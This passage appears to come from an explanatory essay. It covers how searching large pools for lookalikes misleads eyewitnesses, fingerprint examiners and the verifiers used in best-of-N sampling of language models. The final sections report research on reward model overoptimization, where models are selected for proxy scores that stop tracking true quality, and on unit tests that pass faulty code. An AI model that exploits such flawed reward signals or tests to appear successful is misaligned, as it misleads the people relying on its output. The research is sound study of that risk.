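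Suppose also that 60 percent of witnesses pick the culprit when he is in the lineup. A witness's choice then has a likelihood ratio of 9 for an ordinary suspect and 3 for a lookalike. The chance that the chosen suspect is guilty also depends on how often the police put the culprit in the lineup.

| Share of lineups that contain the culprit | Chance that a chosen suspect is guilty, if innocent suspects look ordinary | The same chance, if innocent suspects are lookalikes |
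|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 35% | 83% | 62% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% |

The middle row is based on a study with the Houston police, which estimated that 65 percent of lineups contained an innocent suspect. Wixted and Mickes (2025) discuss the study in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*.

Mock witnesses know only the description, which the lookalike fits no better than the fillers do, so about one sixth of them would pick him. Only someone who had seen the culprit's face would find the lookalike's face familiar. A lineup can therefore pass the usual test of fairness and still be very unfair to him.

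One theory of why lineups work makes the problem look worse. According to this theory, a witness who sees six faces that all fit the description learns to ignore the features they share and rely on the features that differ. But a face search compares whole faces, so the lookalike it finds will tend to share those features with the culprit too.

The problem arises with any suspect the police find through his appearance, including someone who resembles an artist's sketch. Fitzgerald contrasts these suspects with people the police find through fingerprints or by following a dog to a house. An eyewitness is a better check on the second group, because the police didn't choose them for their faces.

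Fitzgerald illustrates misleading resemblance with the case of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom a crime victim pointed out on the street. Four more victims then picked him out of lineups. If each of the four had a 6.7 percent chance of picking him by mistake, the chance of all four doing so would be about 1 in 50,000. If his resemblance to the attacker raised each chance to 20 percent, the combined chance would be 1 in 625. Agreement among several witnesses is therefore much weaker evidence if the suspect looks like the man they all saw.

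### Choosing from a list of candidates

Before a witness sees a lineup, somebody has to choose a suspect from the software's list. In the passport experiment by White and colleagues, people did this even worse with children's faces than with adults', making errors more than 60 percent of the time.

Some groups do better than the students and passport officers in that study. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes two kinds of expert, trained forensic examiners and *super-recognizers*, people with unusual natural ability to identify faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* tested police super-recognizers on pairs of faces, using software to choose similar-looking faces for the pairs that didn't match, and confirmed that they did better than ordinary people. Fitzgerald also cites a study of 99 professional reviewers. Those who did more than 50 reviews a day erred 10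 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did ten or fewer. Practice may explain this, or agencies may give the most work to their best reviewers.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, two psychologists at Towson University asked whether information shown with search results can mislead the person reviewing them. They showed 149 members of the public a surveillance image of a robber and three faces that a program had supposedly found, none of which was the robber's. Each face came with a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants could answer "none of them", but 73.8 percent picked one of the three innocent men.

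The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants, but not whom they accused. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with a score of 98 at 4.2 on average and the face with a score of 84 at 3.2. Among those who named somebody, 34.5 percent chose the face with the highest score and 33.6 percent chose the face with the lowest.

A second task replaced the scores with random biographies. This time 56.8 percent named somebody, and about half of them chose the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Another 26 percent chose the man who was supposedly in prison at the time of the robbery. The researchers suspect that those participants noticed the prison sentence but missed its dates.

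The contrast between scores and biographies is hard to interpret because the faces in the first task were all white and those in the second were all black. Participants also did badly on an attention check. Because the robber was never among the candidates, the experiment can't show how much a correct choice would be worth. The 73.8 percent is still striking because the faces were not close matches. The researchers found them through a web image search, and only one had an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale. A search of millions of photographs should find much more convincing matches.

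A candidate list is more dangerous than a lineup because it has no fillers. If the 73.8 percent who chose someone had spread their choices evenly over a lineup with one suspect and five fillers, only 12.3 percent would have accused the suspect. The candidate list had three suspects and no fillers, so all 73.8 percent accused somebody the police might investigate.

Other experiments suggest that a computer's verdict can affect people's decisions, not just their impressions. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes three experiments in which participants compared pairs of faces, some labeled with a supposed computer decision. When the label was inconclusive, participants recognized pairs of different people as different only 40 to 69 percent of the time. They generally did even worse when the label was wrong. The Towson scores may have had less effect because 84, 90 and 98 all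 sound like a match.

### Fillers for a face search

An examiner who compares a suspect's photograph with a video could also use a lineup. In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) tested this with 541 students, who compared a still from a staged crime video with one mugshot on some trials and six on others. They could see the still throughout, so they didn't need to remember it.

When the culprit was absent, 59 percent of students picked somebody from the six mugshots. Yuen had not designated any of the six as the suspect, so the risk to an innocent suspect depends on what we assume about him. If he is as likely to be picked as the others, his risk is 59 percent divided by six, or about 10 percent. But students mostly picked the same few faces, and on average fewer than three of the six were plausible choices. For a second estimate, Yuen assumed that the innocent suspect was one of the plausible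 ones.

| Procedure | Students who pick the culprit when he is present | Students who pick the innocent suspect when the culprit is absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mugshot | 83% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Lineup, innocent suspect as likely a choice as anyone else | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Lineup, innocent suspect a plausible choice | 65% | 23% | 2.8 |

So the fillers made a choice more informative only if the innocent suspect was no more likely to be picked than the average filler. Otherwise the lineup was worse than showing one mugshot, because it made him slightly more likely to be picked and made students miss more culprits. Yuen points out that suspects in video cases are often investigated because of how they look, which makes the last row more realistic. Even that row may be too favourable for a face search, because research assistants picked all the innocent faces to resemble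 the culprit, and the top hit from a large database could look more like the culprit than any of those faces did.

The obvious remedy is to find fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. Yuen describes a suggestion by the eyewitness researcher Gary Wells that police send the culprit's image to a face recognition system in a distant place. The people it returns will resemble the culprit, but the police will know they are innocent because they were far away when the crime happened. The Towson researchers similarly suggest that candidate lists include lookalikes who died before the crime.

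Either method would compare the top hit with the top hits of searches that couldn't have found the culprit, much as physicists compare a bump in their data with the largest bumps in simulations that contain only background. The second database should be about as large as the first, because the best match from a much smaller one will usually look less like the culprit, and the suspect will still stand out.

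Very similar fillers may also make it harder for witnesses to pick a guilty suspect. Bergold and Heaton (2018), in *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?*, used software to choose fillers who resembled the suspect from databases of 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 photographs. Larger databases produced more similar fillers, and witnesses then picked the culprit less often when he was in the lineup and were less likely to reject the lineup when he wasn't. The fillers they picked were not put at risk, but some of the extra filler picks replaced picks of the culprit. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, found that similarity made no difference to how well witnesses told guilty suspects from innocent ones. It is therefore uncertain how much similar fillers reduce identifications of guilty suspects.

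Software may also be bad at choosing fillers that a witness will find convincing. In *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), 3,000 people watched a staged crime and then saw a lineup with fillers chosen either by software or by people. Witnesses picked the innocent suspect more often when software had chosen the fillers, at high, medium and low levels of similarity. One explanation is that software rates the similarity of faces differently from people. If so, a witness should also find some top hits of a face search less similar to the culprit than the software rates them, which would make the witness a more independent check.

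### Witnesses who search for themselves

A witness may look for the culprit on social media before the police arrange a lineup. Elphick, Philpot and colleagues studied how this affects memory in *Digital Detectives* (2021). Their 285 participants watched a 30-second video of a man stealing a handbag in a bar. Some then browsed a mock social media page showing people interested in attending the same event, including either the thief or a lookalike. The others did an unrelated task. A week later, everyone saw a lineup of six.

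When the thief was in the lineup, 45 percent of people who had seen no social media page picked him, as did 45 percent of those who had seen his profile, but only 11 percent of those who had seen the lookalike's profile. Most of that last group rejected the whole lineup, which didn't include the lookalike. Perhaps the lookalike's face had partly replaced the thief's in their memory.

In the other lineups, the lookalike took the thief's place. Of the 44 people who had not seen his profile, 17 picked somebody, and four of those picked the lookalike. His share of the picks was close to the one-sixth expected for an ordinary suspect and well below the half assumed in the example above. Of the 42 people who had seen his profile, 19 picked somebody, and ten of those picked him. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and Elphick and colleagues found no significant effect.

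The researchers used only one lookalike, an acquaintance they judged a good match. Another man might have fooled far more witnesses, or fewer. But the experiment clearly showed that a lookalike can make a witness miss the real culprit. This also matters to an innocent suspect, because the police may keep investigating him.

### Confident witnesses and accurate software

Witnesses are more reliable than their reputation suggests if the police run a fair lineup and pay attention to how confident the witness is. Wixted and Mickes conclude that suspects whom witnesses pick with high confidence at a first lineup are very likely to be guilty. The Houston results rely on a statistical model, because nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty. But a laboratory study that copied the main features of the Houston procedure led to similar conclusions, and its researchers knew who the culprit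 was. Far fewer witnesses were highly confident after a poor view of the culprit, but those few were still mostly right. Wixted and Mickes leave open whether this holds for extremely poor views.

BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes 161 wrongful convictions in which a witness confidently identified the wrong person in court. In the 92 cases with information about the witness's original confidence, none of the witnesses had been confident at first. These cases may exaggerate the pattern, since defence lawyers have a particular reason to look for evidence of early doubt. Still, they suggest that some juries would have decided differently if they had paid more attention to the first identification than to the one in court.

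These results may not carry over to suspects found by a face search. A witness is probably confident when a face closely matches her memory, and a face search looks for people who resemble the culprit. In Yuen's experiment, 91.7 percent of the suspects whom students picked from lineups with high confidence were guilty, if innocent suspects were no more tempting than fillers. This fell to 85.9 percent if innocent suspects were plausible choices, and to 70.6 percent if everyone in the lineup was a suspect, as on a candidate list. High confidence was still informative in the last case, but the error rate was more than three times as high as in the first.

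A witness could do better than these students, because she may have information that the search didn't use. If the camera recorded only a blurred face from above and she spoke to the culprit across a counter, she might reject a lookalike at once. The worst case is a witness who saw little more than the camera recorded.

Face recognition software can also outperform eyewitnesses. In a 2024 comparison, 237 people watched six surveillance videos of real crimes and tried to pick the culprit from a lineup after each one. A program called FaceNet compared frames from the same videos with the same lineup photographs. With clear videos, the program matched the culprit 43 percent of the time and the innocent suspect 11 percent, while the witnesses picked the culprit 34 percent of the time and the innocent suspect 15 percent. With unclear videos, the program's rates were 39 and 15 percent, while the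 witnesses picked the innocent suspect (28 percent) more often than the culprit (24 percent).

The program had an advantage over the witnesses because it could look at the video frames while they relied on memory. Software used in police work has the same advantage. When the program's similarity score was in the highest range, its match was always correct. But it was choosing among the few faces in a lineup, and people had rated most of those faces as not very similar to the culprit. A program that searches millions of faces is much more likely to find an innocent person with an equally high score. The perfect record on six videos is therefore weak evidence about the top hit of a large search.

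As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which software searched a large database for a culprit's face and witnesses then saw its top hit in a lineup. Recent research has concentrated on fillers. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, for example, is about generating them with AI. A direct test would be fairly simple. Witnesses to a staged crime could see a lineup containing either the top hit of a search that was certain to miss the culprit, or an innocent man who fitted the description. Repeating this with databases of different sizes would show how quickly the top hit's risk of being wrongly identified grows.

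### Requiring evidence before a lineup

In a 2020 review of how police should conduct lineups, Wells and colleagues discussed *evidence-based suspicion*, which means having evidence that a particular person probably committed the crime before showing him to a witness. Fitting the witness's description isn't enough, because many people fit it. Yuen argues that resembling a face on video isn't enough either, for the same reason. A very high similarity score from a sharp image could be an exception. But a witness who then picks the suspect may partly be responding to the same resemblance, so the police would still need another kind of evidence.

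Suppose a top hit has a 10 percent chance of being the culprit. If a witness picks him from a lineup with a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the lookalike example, the chance rises to only 25 percent. Now suppose the police first discover that his phone was near the scene, which is 20 times more likely if he is the culprit. This alone raises the chance to 69 percent, and the witness's choice then raises it to 87 percent. The phone record is much stronger evidence than the witness's choice because, like the earlier footprint, it does not depend on the man's face.

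As with a DNA match, the order makes no difference to the final figure if neither result influences the other. But if the police check the phone record first, they may find nothing and never show the man to the witness. If they did show him to her, she might pick him by mistake and become more certain by the trial, as the victim in Courtney's case did.

Some police rules now reflect part of this reasoning. Fitzgerald cites a 2023 Detroit policy that forbids arrests based only on a face search and an eyewitness. In a 2026 draft for comment, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for comparing faces, tells investigators not to rely on an eyewitness alone to corroborate a face search. Both still allow police to hold the lineup before they find other corroboration. Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification* reports that some departments require corroboration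 before a witness sees the suspect, but that it is unclear how often officers comply.

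## Experiments with fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners, like people who review face searches, judge candidates that software picked for their resemblance to the evidence. In most experiments, though, the examiners accept far fewer wrong candidates than face reviewers do. Most of the exceptions come from experiments with unusually similar prints.

### How a fingerprint search finds lookalikes

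The ridges on a fingertip end or split in two at points called *minutiae*. A full print of one finger contains 40 to 100 of them (Gibb and Riemen, 2023, *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*), but prints from crime scenes are usually partial and smudged. An examiner or the software marks the minutiae in the crime-scene print, and the software searches for stored prints with a similar arrangement. It lists the most similar print first, and an examiner typically compares the first 10 to 20 with the crime-scene print. As *First impressions matter* explains, the makers of these systems have never claimed that the software can determine who left a crime-scene print.

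A *close non-match* is a print from the wrong finger that resembles the crime-scene print closely enough that it could mislead an examiner. Busey, Silapiruiti and Vanderkolk (2014) simulated the growth of a database in *The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size in fingerprint database searches*. At first the extra prints mostly help, because the database is more likely to include the culprit. That benefit levels off while the number of close non-matches keeps rising, so beyond some size, adding prints makes it harder to distinguish the culprit's print from close non-matches.

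Examiners have some protection against chance similarities because they can use details besides the arrangement of minutiae. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, mention the contours of ridges, creases and pores. A print from the wrong finger that the software picked for its minutiae may differ in these details, but a smudged crime-scene print may not show them.

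### Error rates from 0.1 to 28 percent

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large experiment, run jointly by the FBI and Noblis, a research organization. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints. The non-matching pairs were difficult and came from searches of the FBI's database, which then covered 58 million people. When examiners judged the crime-scene print clear enough to identify someone, they called 6 of 4,083 non-matching pairs a match, or about 0.1 percent.

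The FBI's database later grew and its software improved. The FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), a call for participants in a second experiment, raised the concern that the new system might return wrong candidates that looked much more like the latent print. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues' *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025) reports the results from 156 examiners, who gave 14,224 responses.

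| Examiner's answer | Pairs from the same finger | Pairs from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Not a match | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Crime-scene print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

These percentages include the unusable prints. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common since 2011, when the rate on the same basis was about 0.11 percent. The rate in the second experiment was nearly twice that, but one examiner made most of the false identifications, and without that person the rate would be about 0.1 percent or less.

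Even a 0.2 percent error rate can add up over a candidate list. If it applied to each of 20 wrong candidates, an examiner would identify an innocent person in about 4 percent of searches that missed the culprit. The true figure is probably lower, since candidates further down the list tend to be easier to reject.

Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, found much higher rates. They included two close non-matches in a mandatory test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. In each pair, the prints agreed at eight minutiae and disagreed at a ninth. Examiners called one pair a match in 17 of 107 responses (15.9 percent) and the other in 27 of 96 (28.1 percent). Written comments suggest that most examiners who erred hadn't noticed any important difference. Others noticed one but dismissed it as a flaw in the image.

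The strength of an examiner's identification as evidence depends heavily on which of these rates applies. If examiners accept 62.6 percent of right candidates, as in the second FBI experiment, and 0.2 percent of wrong ones, an identification has a likelihood ratio of roughly 300. If they accept wrong candidates as often as in the harder of Koehler and Liu's pairs, the ratio would be about 2.

### Why the results differ

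Chance can't explain the gap. The second FBI experiment used 151 non-matching pairs (To and Cuellar 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*), so each received about 75 responses. If one of them had been as misleading as the easier of Koehler and Liu's pairs, we would expect about 12 examiners to have called it a match. But no two examiners made the same false identification.

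Either the Chinese test used more misleading pairs, or its participants were easier to mislead. Other researchers had already tested one of its two pairs. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reports that this pair fooled 11 of 124 examiners in a 2013 study funded by the US government, and 3 of 29 experienced examiners in a later study. These rates, 9 and 10 percent, are lower than Koehler and Liu's 16 percent, though the difference could be chance. They are still dozens of times higher than the rates in the FBI experiments, so the choice of pairs seems to explain most of the disagreement.

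Experiments with less extreme lookalikes produced false positive rates in between. In a 2012 study that Eldridge and colleagues describe, 158 experts examined close non-matches from a database of about 600 million fingerprint images and had a false positive rate of 2.2 percent. Tangen and colleagues searched 67 million prints for the most similar wrong candidates. Experts with unlimited time accepted 2.8 percent of them as matches, a rate based on only two errors in 72 decisions. With 20 seconds per pair, they accepted 8.5 percent.

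The answers examiners could give may also matter. Koehler and Liu's instructions discouraged "inconclusive", in keeping with Chinese practice, so some examiners may have guessed when they would otherwise have declined to decide. But Eldridge and colleagues removed that option and still saw very few false identifications, even though they had cropped the prints to hide obvious differences. Their participants knew the experiment was about close non-matches and were probably on guard. Examiners in ordinary casework don't get such a warning about a particular print.

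The participants differed too. The FBI experiments recruited American examiners, and most of those in the first were volunteers, while the Chinese test was compulsory. Volunteers may be more skilled or more careful than average. An overall error rate can also depend heavily on who signs up. One examiner made most of the errors in the second FBI experiment, and the rate could have been half as high without that person or several times higher with a few more like them.

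Hicklin and colleagues suggest that precautions for searches of the FBI's new system may be working at agencies that have adopted them. That is plausible, but a low overall error rate doesn't show what caused it. To find out, researchers could give the same pairs of prints to examiners from agencies with and without those precautions.

The FBI experiments are better evidence about difficult search results in general, while Koehler and Liu's work is better evidence about how examiners handle exceptionally close non-matches. Neither measures how often searches return them. If one search in 1,000 returned a print as misleading as those in the Chinese test, a random sample of 151 search results would have only a 14 percent chance of including one. Such prints turn up in real cases, as when the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Close Non-Match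 Assessment* (2021), from the US standards body OSAC, noted that there was little scientific data on the overall risk.

*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) gives other reasons for caution about low error rates. Much of the research comes from a single group using data from the Noblis-FBI partnership. Examiners also know they are being tested, which may make them less willing to declare a match. Laboratories have no standard rule for how much similarity is enough, so the measured rates describe a mixture of methods rather than one that another laboratory could copy.

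### How the order of the list affects examiners

In the experiments above, examiners mostly saw one candidate at a time, but in real work they usually see a ranked list, and the ranking can influence them. In 2012 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues tested this with 23 examiners during their normal casework. The researchers supplied 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each and varied the position of the matching print.

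Examiners were more likely to falsely identify a print at the top of the list, sometimes even when the right print was further down. The position of the right print also affected how often they wrongly rejected it or called it inconclusive. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* adds that examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the software's first choice.

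Spending longer on the first print is reasonable in ordinary casework, because a good search usually ranks the right print first when the database contains it. But if the ranking also makes an examiner more willing to accept that print, her identification partly repeats the software's result. The ranking can also make her careless about the lower candidates. Gibb and Riemen warn that examiners may start to skip them if 95 percent of successful searches put the right print first.

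The obvious precautions are to hide the similarity scores and shuffle the list. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police were considering both, but that the effects needed more research. Shuffling would remove the influence of rank, but it might make examiners spend more time on unlikely candidates. Even with both precautions, a close non-match would look just as similar to the crime-scene print.

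### Recording features first

The Dutch police require an examiner to analyse the crime-scene print before seeing the candidate print. Otherwise she might work backwards from the clear candidate print, looking in the smudged crime-scene print for features she now expects to find. This circular reasoning is especially dangerous when the candidate is a close non-match, because most of the features she expects will be there, and she may imagine the rest.

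Seeing the candidate print affects what examiners report. When 170 American examiners marked the features of crime-scene prints before and after seeing a candidate, they added or deleted minutiae in 90 percent of the comparisons that ended in an identification. Some of these changes were probably improvements, since a clear candidate print can draw attention to a real feature that the examiner had overlooked. If examiners record the features they find before seeing the candidate, a reviewer can give less weight to any they add later. But the 90 percent figure doesn't show how many false identifications this record prevents.

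### Blind verification

If a laboratory sends a second examiner only the pairs that the first called a match, she can guess the first one's conclusion. Ulery and colleagues point out that a blind check must therefore include some pairs that the first examiner did not call a match. The Dutch police have two examiners check each hit separately. If they disagree, three more can examine the prints and discuss them, and the most cautious opinion prevails if they still can't agree. American standards call for a second examiner to check identifications but don't require that check to be blind.

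The two FBI experiments suggest that blind verification would catch nearly all false identifications of the kind they measured, because no two examiners made the same one. In 2011, five of the six errors were on pairs that a large majority of examiners correctly rejected. But the errors were not entirely unrelated, since four of the five crime-scene prints involved came from galvanized metal treated in a way that often made the ridges look light instead of dark.

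Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested verification. Their 109 examiners made 42 false identifications, a rate of 3 percent. The researchers sent 17 of these to other examiners for independent verification, and none agreed with the original answer. When examiners unknowingly rechecked their own false identifications, they repeated about 31 percent of them. Other examiners were therefore much better at catching a mistake than the examiner who had made it.

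Pacheco and colleagues also told some examiners what two earlier examiners had concluded. These examiners repeated false identifications 3.5 percent of the time, but the numbers are too small to show that knowing the earlier answers made them less reliable. They confirmed 73 percent of correct identifications, compared with 94 percent under independent verification. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two conditions used different prints.

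These results may be too encouraging for database searches. The wrong prints in the Miami-Dade experiment came from a set of ten people, not from a search for lookalikes, and many of the errors appeared to be clerical. A second examiner is unlikely to repeat a clerical error, but she may well accept the same close non-match, because even a blind verifier sees the same resemblance the first examiner saw. If 28 percent of examiners wrongly accept a pair, as they did with the harder pair in the Chinese test, a blind verifier will agree with a false identification of that pair 28 percent of the time.

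Ulery and colleagues measured this kind of dependence for wrong rejections, which were common enough to study. The average examiner wrongly rejected 5.3 percent of matching pairs. If the errors had been independent, two examiners would both have rejected about 0.3 percent of matching pairs. The estimate from the data was 0.85 percent, because distorted prints misled many examiners in the same way. A second examiner would still have prevented most of these errors, but laboratories often don't verify rejections.

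### The cost of caution

Examiners regard a false identification as a worse error than a missed match, and their decisions reflect this. In the second FBI experiment, they identified only 62.6 percent of the matching pairs. Some of the remaining pairs probably had crime-scene prints too poor for anyone to use. But in the 2011 experiment, 23 percent of all answers on matching pairs were not identifications even though at least one other examiner had identified the same pair.

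Examiners need skill as well as a strict threshold for declaring a match. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* describes an experiment in which new trainees were more reluctant than untrained people to declare a match, but no better at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones. Trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience did about as well as qualified experts.

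Adding fillers had a similar effect to early training. In one of the experiments in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, people acting as examiners compared a crime-scene print either with the suspect's print alone or with the suspect's print and fillers, which were prints from other people. With fillers, participants matched the crime-scene print to the suspect in 27 percent of trials, down from 48 percent without them, but they weren't significantly better at telling whether the suspect's print really matched.

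Using several skilled examiners can reduce both kinds of error. Tangen and colleagues combined the untimed decisions of three experts by majority vote. The share of matching pairs they accepted rose from 85 percent for individuals to 96 percent, while the share of lookalikes they accepted fell from 2.8 percent to zero. The same method failed with novices. Individual novices accepted 76 percent of matching pairs and 60 percent of lookalikes, so a yes from one of them was weak evidence of a match. Groups of three novices accepted 79 percent of both, so a yes from a group was no evidence of a match.

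## Experiments with best-of-N sampling and imperfect verifiers

Researchers can study the effect of a larger search more easily with language models than with fingerprint databases, which are hard to make a thousand times larger. They ask a model for one answer to a question, then a hundred, then ten thousand, and measure how often the verifier's top-scoring answer is right. In most of these experiments, they check that answer against a known answer, a stricter set of tests or a more trusted reward model, rather than having a person confirm it. This shows how often the verifier lets a wrong answer through.

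### Measuring the strength of a search

Researchers often describe the strength of a search by its *KL divergence*, which measures how much the returned answers differ from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N sampling, the formula is

log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. To derive it, let u be an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The top one of N has a density of N × u^(N − 1), because any of the N answers could be the one at u, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the returned answers. That equals log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/N.

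The formula gives 0 for one sample, 1.4 for ten, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula is in general only an upper limit on the true divergence. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, choosing among a thousand copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

### How too much searching lowers quality

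Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of stronger search. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they used a proxy to pick the best of N answers and checked the gold model's score for that answer.

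The proxy score kept rising as N grew, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over an ordinary answer closely followed the curve

d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how strongly further searching counteracts the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, this takes four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 100 samples, the gain would disappear at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

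Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more data. A larger model wrote better answers, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

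The ordinary winner's curse can't explain the decline, because with Gaussian errors it only makes the true gain smaller than the proxy's scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

They found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to write high-scoring answers instead of choosing among finished ones. The curve there was d(α − β log d). Penalizing the model for moving away from its original version worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits models trained on human preferences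 without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so length was probably not the only flaw.

These experiments may understate the problem. The gold model and the proxies had the same basic design, so they may share errors that people would not make. The gold model also can't reveal answers that fool people, because the experiments treat its scores as the truth.

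### A ceiling for checks that accept or reject

Many verifiers give no score and only accept or reject. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability τp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted answer, the probability that it is right is

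τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but it doesn't change the probability that an accepted sample is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted sample is correct are p/(1 − p) × τ/f, where p is the probability that a sample is correct, τ is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and f is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one.

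Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. The model solves an easier problem on 20 percent of attempts and a harder one on 1 percent. In the table, a search counts as a failure if the verifier rejects every answer.

| Samples | Easier problem: at least one is right | Easier problem: returned answer is right | Harder problem: at least one is right | Harder problem: returned answer is right |
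|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 82% | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 82% | nearly 100% | 15% |

With 1,000 samples, the model is almost certain to have solved the harder problem at least once, yet the system returns a wrong answer 85 percent of the time. The verifier is no worse on this problem than on the easier one, but here 99 of every 100 answers it checks are wrong. With five samples, the ceiling is barely noticeable, and the system does nearly as well as it would if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

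A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer has no such ceiling. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs comes close to being one. Like the strict reviewer discussed earlier, it can reject many correct proofs without doing much harm.

A verifier's rejection of correct answers does more harm when there are few attempts. In the table, using the verifier on a single sample lowers success from 20 to 18 percent. Iyengar found a larger drop for an AI agent that fixes software bugs. With one attempt per bug, discarding the fixes that a language model doubted lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

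### Tests that let faulty programs through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* how much this ceiling matters for computer programs. They had models write solutions to short programming problems until one passed the problem's *unit tests*, which run a program on a few inputs and check its output. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the unit tests because they used only whole numbers.

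Among programs that passed the unit tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be faulty. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Most of the problem came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program does harm. When the harm from a faulty program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was large enough, making no attempts was best. This was true even if the attempts were free.

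The model solves most easy problems within a few attempts, so the problems that still need a twentieth attempt are mostly hard. As the table shows, a program that passes on a hard problem is much more likely to be wrong. So a developer who checked only the programs that passed on the first attempt would underestimate how many later ones are faulty, even though later attempts at the same problem are no worse than earlier ones.

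Iyengar reanalysed these data and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The unit tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but the two results seem to describe different shares. They measured how many accepted programs were wrong, while he measured how many wrong programs the tests accepted.

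A stronger model's accepted programs can be wrong less often even when the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a weak model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Four of the 24 accepted programs are wrong, or 17 percent. A strong model writes 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Three of its 93 accepted programs are wrong, or 3 percent, even though the tests are six times as likely to miss one of its mistakes.

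A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's mistakes may therefore be far too low for a better model. Iyengar found the same tendency in 16 of 19 reward models that scored answers to mathematics problems. It disappeared when he adjusted the pass marks so that 90 percent of each model's right answers passed, but unit tests can't be adjusted this way because they have no pass mark.

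### When the highest score wins

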